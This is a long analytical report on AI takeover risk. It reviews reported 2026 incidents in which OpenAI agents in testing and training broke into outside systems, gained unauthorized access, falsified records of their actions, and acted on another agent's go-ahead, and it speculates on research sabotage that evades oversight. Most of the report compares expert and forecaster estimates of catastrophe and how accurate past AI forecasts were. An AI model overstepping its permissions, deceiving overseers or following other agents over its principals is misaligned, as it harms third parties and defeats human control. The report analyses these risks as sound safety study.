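Some details strengthen his case. In July, many agents had the correct answer but kept attacking for days because they expected the scoring program to reject it. This is a small example of agents seeking more power to protect a reward they already have, and it weakens one doubt about takeover, which was that an agent that wanted only a high score might seize it and then stop. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One agent paused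 because it recognized that running commands on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

The evidence about deception is mixed. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contain deliberately false outputs. But all the examples the investigators saw were tests of the method that a reader would easily notice. Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. This difference is important because a takeover attempt would depend on deceiving people.

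OpenAI's evidence from training is more relevant to future risk than the damage is. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to touch and shared data without permission. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing and may have made the model more likely to probe systems in the security test. This supports Christiano's claim that rewarding high scores can teach agents to overstep their limits. It does not show that more training of the same kind would make them want to control people.

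So the milder reading is right about the harm, but Christiano is right that the badly built enclosure was not the only cause of the behaviour. OpenAI accepts part of his view. It attributed the breach partly to misalignment and called it a "warning shot" about loss of control, although it would have been more convenient for the company to describe it as an ordinary security lapse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence, speaking only for herself, and added that it might be the last such warning.

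### Other unauthorized actions

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of several events that OpenAI disclosed that summer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an earlier one, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI has published enough dates to estimate the delays for the later events.

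| Date in 2026 | Actor | Consequence | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-May | Unreleased OpenAI model in internal use | Posted private test results on GitHub | At least 10 weeks |
| From 12 May | OpenAI agents in training | Exchanged messages without permission | 12 weeks |
| 9 July | OpenAI agents in the ExploitGym test | Took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | At most 7 weeks |
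| July | The same group of agents | Used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read | At most 3 weeks |
| 11 July | The same group of agents | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and later took limited private data | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| 19 July | The same group of agents | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | At most 6 weeks |

The Modal case may involve one of the four accounts, so the rows may not describe six separate events. The table can include only companies that published dates, so OpenAI's presence in every row doesn't show that its agents misbehave more often than its competitors' agents.

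The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face within days because the victim announced it. The two events from May had no victim with a reason to disclose them, and they became public only after at least ten weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI celebrated the mathematical achievements of the model that had posted on GitHub but did not mention its misbehaviour. The company did voluntarily withdraw that model, then returned it to internal use after improving its safeguards.

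The law might not have made disclosure faster. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, said that even the attack on Hugging Face apparently would not count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but those reports are confidential, the law sets no minimum standard for their content, and state officials cannot order a company to change anything.

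Every event in the table happened in training, testing or internal use. This is a problem for the argument about lagging defences, which assumes that the period before a capability spreads is relatively safe. These models broke into another company without any criminal needing access to them. Rules that apply when a developer releases a product would also come too late to prevent such incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer interviewed, compares the attack to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

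On the other hand, OpenAI's finding about the ChatGPT harness suggests that the same model would be much less dangerous as a finished product. Incidents in testing may therefore be a poor guide to how public products behave. They are more relevant to takeover, which could begin inside a developer, where systems run with fewer restrictions.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

These cases show that AI agents sometimes break into outside systems when nobody has asked them to, and that their developer may take weeks to notice. One well-documented case is enough to show this, but estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many times it could have happened. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, but that is not the number OpenAI was running. Many of them also influenced one another, so their actions are closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

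AISI's test, which found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, is more useful for this purpose because the total number of runs is known. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. The rate is also specific to the models and tasks tested, so it shouldn't be applied to office workers who use an agent to edit a spreadsheet.

The incidents give even less information about the chance of a far worse one. If six independent incidents each had a 39 percent chance of turning into a catastrophe, all six would still end harmlessly about 5 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standard, six harmless incidents would therefore be compatible with any chance from zero to 39 percent. An estimate within that range has to be based on why the agents stopped where they did.

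The investigation of the July breach was narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to cover only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration over seven days, which excluded the training runs in May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators did not assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's separate report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should settle questions including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

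Known incidents are also unrepresentative, because people notice the ones that crash a service or trip an alarm at another company. Transformer describes how a model that helps with AI research could, less noticeably, alter a few numbers or steer researchers away from useful results. Nobody knows in advance what the right results are, so such sabotage would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. A model could weaken human oversight this way for months without causing anything a company would recognise as an incident.

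## What forecasters say over different time horizons

The incidents don't establish a rate, so any probability of a takeover or another mass catastrophe is someone's estimate. For ten years, researchers have collected such estimates from machine learning researchers, specialists in existential risk, forecasters with good records and the general public. The estimates depend heavily on the question's deadline and on whether the question counts a takeover in which nobody dies.

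### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

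For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. (Half of a group gives a higher number than its median and half a lower one.)

The gap was wider for AI alone. The AI experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from AI were 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' were 0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 as 0.0001 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) gives estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38 percent from the superforecasters and 3 percent from the AI experts.

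The superforecasters' comparison of nuclear and AI risk also depended heavily on the deadline. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as one caused by AI by 2030 (0.5 percent against 0.01 percent), but less than twice as likely by 2100 (4 percent against 2.13 percent).

### The same question in 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and again included a question about AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

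A Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr gives the median estimates of forecasters who did not have to assume a particular speed of progress. The experts' medians were 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent for the same years.

The institute also described two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent in the slow world, and 1, 5 and 10 percent in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason for the difference is that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, so the argument about lagging defences also applies to the largest disasters.

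The panel's experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI in the rapid world and about 30 percent in the slow world. Some forecasters found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others thought the older dangers would remain substantial by themselves.

Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2030 rose tenfold, even though almost half of the time to that deadline had passed, while their estimate for 2100 hardly changed. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12 to 5 percent. This may only be because the institute asked different experts, since the tournament recruited people from fields concerned with existential risk.

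A low forecast may also assume that people will act to reduce the danger. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before hundreds of millions could die. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 0.3 percent forecast is low partly because some panelists expected governments to act, so the risk would be higher if governments took the forecast as a reason to do nothing.

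### How much of the risk falls before 2030

Dividing a group's risk estimate for 2030 by its estimate for 2100 gives the share of the risk through 2100 that falls by 2030. This share alone is misleading because the years to 2030 are a small part of the period. The table therefore also gives the average risk per year, taking "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year.

| Group and scenario | Share of the risk to 2100 that falls before the end of 2030 | Share of the time | Yearly risk until 2030 | Yearly risk, 2031–2050 | Yearly risk, 2051–2100 |
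|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 4% | 6% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 6% | 6% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 4% | 6% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 6% | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

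In 2022, both groups expected the rest of the decade to be much safer than the two decades after it. The superforecasters gave a year before 2030 about a thirtieth of the risk of a year in the 2030s or 2040s. By 2026, the experts saw little difference in annual risk. They placed 6 percent of the century's risk before the end of 2030, a period that makes up 6 percent of the time left in the century. If progress is rapid, they think the most dangerous years have already begun.

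These shares are approximate because dividing one median by another does not give a typical forecaster's own share. Suppose three people give 0.1, 1 and 0.01 percent for 2030, and 10, 1 and 2 percent for 2100. The medians are 0.1 and 2 percent, which gives an early share of 5 percent. But their own shares are 1, 100 and 0.5 percent, with a median of 1 percent. When the institute calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, it avoided this problem by working out each respondent's ratio first.

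The figures also do not isolate takeover risk. Panelists considered engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as AI systems turning against people, and one wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths involve human decisions. A takeover that left people alive would not count. The 6 percent is therefore the early share of the risk of mass death from AI by any route, and the early share of takeover risk could be higher or lower.

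### Harm on a smaller scale

Forecasters give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also considered an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters, and 35 percent among the public. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that if it happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031 and an even chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031 for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

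The experts think this sort of event is 31 times as likely as a global catastrophe by 2050. An event that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million both count, and the experts did not forecast how far the event would exceed the minimum severity. Their answers therefore do not show whether this sort of event or a global catastrophe has the greater expected loss.

Crime is more predictable. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Even that would be the total from a year of separate crimes rather than the damage from a single event. The experts also gave about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian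 by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced far more alarming estimates for 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective countermeasures, they put five of the risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

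Much of the difference from LEAP's 0.3 percent comes from how the MIT study defined "catastrophe". Its definition was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's smaller event is a fairer comparison because it has the same financial threshold, though its threshold for deaths is much lower. The experts gave that event about a 16 percent chance of happening by 2031.

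The two studies' estimates may still differ. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would range from 10 percent, with risks that always struck together, to 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18), with independent risks. The two studies can both be right if the 18 risks overlap heavily, or if the MIT panel was thinking mostly of damage to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's question did not cover.

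### Epidemics with help from AI

The most specific forecasts of near-term harm concern biology. In one study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls the study the largest of its kind. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

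At 0.3 percent a year, such an epidemic has a 0.9 percent chance of happening within three years and a 9 percent chance within thirty. At 1.5 percent a year, the chances are 4.4 and 36 percent. Participants in the study also considered safeguards. Safeguards would have to prevent four out of five of these epidemics to bring the annual risk from 1.5 percent back to the 0.3 percent baseline.

The condition was hypothetical when the institute wrote the question, but models now do better than experts on written tests of this kind. That does not make 1.5 percent the current estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of the laboratory trial with novices. They also said that if a future trial found AI made novices five times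 as successful, the likelihood of an epidemic would double.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. In the original study, good test results raised the experts' estimate fivefold. In the later one, a fivefold improvement in practical work only doubled the estimate, even though such an improvement is much stronger evidence of danger. The later forecasters had seen how little a high test score helped beginners, and they may have thought more about what else an attacker needs. Either way, the experts in the original study probably gave too much weight to tests when they made their higher estimate.

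These forecasts allow a rough comparison to replace the report's earlier one, which used invented numbers. If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,200 deaths a year. LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.07 percent a year until 2030. With at least 800 million deaths in a catastrophe, the expected loss is more than 500,000 deaths a year. To match that, an epidemic would have to kill about 44 million people on average, or about 15 million using the superforecasters' lower estimate of the catastrophe risk.

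An engineered epidemic could be that deadly, and one that killed 800 million people would be among the catastrophes LEAP's experts had in mind. The calculation is therefore a reason to focus on the worst cases, but it doesn't show that takeover is the most important of them.

### Extinction and loss of power in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the events in this report. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

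For one question, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent at least 25 percent.

The median doubled in a year, from 5 percent in the 2023 survey to 10 percent, but worry grew less than that. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few respondents change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

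This survey's question is closer to takeover than the Forecasting Research Institute's, because it counts a permanent loss of power even if nobody dies. But it has no deadline, so a researcher who thinks a takeover would come in 2029 and one who thinks it would come in 2250 could both answer 10 percent. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the risk falls in the early years, or to compare that share with the other forecasts.

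The same researchers rated a list of possible harms over the next thirty years, and the order was very different. Eighty-three percent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, around 70 percent for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

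Respondents may worry more about deepfakes because deepfakes are certain to happen, and still think extinction is a realistic possibility. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Neither result contradicts a median of 10 percent.

Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what is asked. A tenth of the people AI Impacts invited took part, and its researchers think the sample under-represents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly reworded version of the 2023 extinction question to survey the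 audience at a Harvard University event about extinction from AI. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the median among the AI researchers surveyed. People who attend such an event are an unusual group, and the change in wording also makes the two medians harder to compare.

A few individuals have given much higher numbers than any panel of experts. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was speaking for himself and called the risk from present models low. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

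*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but did not give a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### The figures side by side

All figures are medians except those for the MIT study. A dash means the table has no figure for that period.

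| Who and when | Event | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | – |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | The same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
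| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | – | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | – | – | 3% | – |
| Machine learning researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | – | – | – | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | about 16% (to 2031) | 62% | – | – |
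| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | about 18% (to 2031) | 70% | – | – |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 alone, or 1.5% with more capable AI | – | – | – |
| MIT panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from one kind of AI risk | over 10% for each of 18 kinds | – | – | – |

The LEAP experts' 0.3 percent, the AI Impacts median of 10 percent and Williams's 70 percent can't be meaningfully averaged, because they cover different periods and conditions. The LEAP forecast ends in 2030, the AI Impacts forecast has no end date, and Williams's covers three years in a world without regulation. The MIT panel's 26.8 percent is the share of members who put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, not a probability.

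A ranking like that one shows only the order of people's worries. A panel that puts cyberattacks first and concentrated power second might think they are 50 and 49 percent likely, or 5 and 0.1 percent. Weapons could also move up the list next year just because people had become less worried about something else.

Readers can also mistake the share of people who hold an opinion for a probability. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 30.4 percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. All of those researchers might put the chance of disaster at 5 percent and consider that very plausible for a risk of this size. With so few respondents, the share itself is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

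To compare a conditional estimate such as Williams's 70 percent with an ordinary forecast, we need to know how likely the condition is and what the risk would be otherwise. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that governments and companies do nothing, and the risk is 5 percent if they act. The overall risk would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 5, or 31 percent. If the chance of inaction were only 10 percent, the overall risk would be 11.5 percent.

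A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The mean may be more useful than the median for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is the mean, 18.3 percent, and using the median of 10 percent would understate the expected loss by almost half. However, the mean depends heavily on a minority with very high answers, and it helps only if the respondents are a sensible group to consult.

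### Danger or speed

Forecasters who disagree about the risk by 2030 or 2100 may think AI is equally dangerous but expect the danger at different times. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to the tournament. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them examine their reasons together. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) discusses the limits of this method, called adversarial collaboration.

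The two groups' forecasts for 2100 were far apart. But 80,000 Hours reports that even the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe over the next thousand years, and that the groups' forecasts for that period were much closer. This suggests they disagreed largely about how quickly a catastrophe might happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic and a worried person both expect a 35 percent chance of disaster over a thousand years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of disaster by 2100 would be about 3 percent. The worried person puts it at 20 percent and so expects the next few decades to be by far the most dangerous. The sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent and so must expect the yearly risk to rise later, perhaps because people will hand over control only gradually.

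The groups may agree less than they seem to, though. The thousand-year question covered major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so their forecasts may have come closer partly because the event was broader. Almost anything could also happen in a thousand years, and no forecaster's reputation depends on the answer.

The tournament's other questions allow a rough check. If a catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, then

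P(catastrophe by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T)

The first factor measures speed and the second mostly danger. The tournament measured AGI by whether Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 75 percent by 2100, and the AI experts gave 9 and 87 percent. Dividing each group's figure for a catastrophe by its figure for AGI gives the second factor:

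| | AGI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030, given AGI | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100, given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 1% | 75% | 2.8% |
| AI experts | 9% | 3.9% | 87% | 13.8% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did, mostly because they thought AGI was nine times as likely to arrive by then. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of AGI by 2100. The experts' estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 was still almost six times as high, because they thought AGI was nearly five times as likely to lead to one by then.

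This is consistent with the thousand-year result, because a forecaster can expect AGI this century and a disaster from it only centuries later. That view is also about speed, specifically how fast AI gains power once it exists. The calculation is fragile because only five AI experts answered the question about AGI, and because AI could cause a catastrophe without being general.

### Timelines and early takeover

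The formula also implies that if a takeover requires AGI, a consistent forecaster cannot give takeover by 2030 a higher probability than AGI by 2030. Estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they don't all forecast the same event.

- In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they had said 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098, although the two events sound almost the same.
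- For LEAP, AGI has to do better than a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an 80 percent chance that it exists before 2100. If it does, the median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.
- The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI progress, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It had moved away from that date and returned to it in an update of November 2026, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.
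- In the poll of 103 researchers, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every type of expert it reviewed has shortened its AGI timelines in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. It places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion.

LEAP's dates imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent). The experts gave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe by then, so they seem to put the risk at around 5 percent if AGI exists. Someone who accepted that 5 percent but thought AGI was 80 percent likely by 2030 could put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at up to 4 percent, about 13 times the experts' 0.3 percent. Most of the risk that LEAP's experts expect by 2050 would then be near-term risk.

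Faster timelines alone don't explain estimates as high as Christiano's 15 percent over three years. LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe only a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050, even when they assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The 1 percent may be low partly because such AI would have existed only briefly by then. But the 5 percent allows twenty more years and is still a third of Christiano's figure.

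Christiano's estimate is for a catastrophic loss of control, which might kill nobody, while LEAP's experts estimated the probability that more than 800 million people would die. An expert who thought takeover three times as likely as mass death could accept Christiano's 15 percent as an estimate for 2050. To accept it for the next three years, the expert would also have to believe that AI can go from matching people to overpowering them within months.

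## How well forecasters have judged AI so far

Forecasts of catastrophe depend partly on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2050 or 2100 yet, but many predictions about AI's abilities have reached their deadlines. Most of them underestimated AI's progress, although the people who expected the fastest progress have sometimes overestimated it.

### The short-run questions of 2022

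By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers general knowledge, and QuALITY asks about long passages of text. The fourth test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

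| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One event happening despite a forecast probability of 25 percent proves little, but four unlikely events together are harder to explain. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been 0.2 percent by the experts' forecasts and 0.003 percent by the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

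The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed.

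The superforecasters may have misjudged AI partly because they underestimated how much companies would spend on it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that they expected spending on training to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34 to 91 percent. Spending doubles in six to seven years at 11 percent growth, and in less than two and a half years at 34 percent.

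An earlier experiment found the same error. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts, both AI experts and superforecasters thought it very unlikely that models would score as high as they did on MATH and similar tests. By the second year the AI experts had partly corrected their error, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

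The institute found that the correlations between the tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. But the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad medal but misjudged the price of hydrogen would get a middling score, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the people who understand AI progress best expect more danger from it.

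### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Such a group seems more likely than most to overestimate AI.

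| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
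| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall: one was too high, two were too low and two were nearly exact. The revenue forecast was far too low. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was also much too low.

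Respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its classification of biological and related risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. They misjudged OpenAI's decision, but the evidence doesn't establish Epoch AI's conclusion that they underestimated how much models could help a novice. A company can raise a classification as a precaution, and the laboratory trial that summer found no clear advantage for novices with AI.

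People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later. This agrees with the tournament's result that short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust.

In the study of epidemics described earlier, biology experts made a larger error about the virology test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of them did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists until 2030, but one did so in early 2025, before the institute published the study that July.

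The LEAP panel is too new to have much of a track record. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members about near-term progress on METR's time horizon, and it should soon be possible to check their answers. But the answers may be hard to score if the best models stay above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

### The fastest forecasts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as a story that detailed could be. Its dates were close to the median forecast that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo held when they started writing.

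The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions several times by estimating how fast each measure moved compared with its story, *AI 2027*. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story appeared. The story had a leading company reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The story predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model fell clearly short at 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

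The worst grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One author told a critic on Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, and less because the speed-up had grown slowly. Either way, the original story overstated how much AI was helping.

By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. They also acknowledged that some predictions unrelated to models' abilities had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Their largest error was expecting a surge of concern about AI, which still had not appeared in the survey of Americans' main worries.

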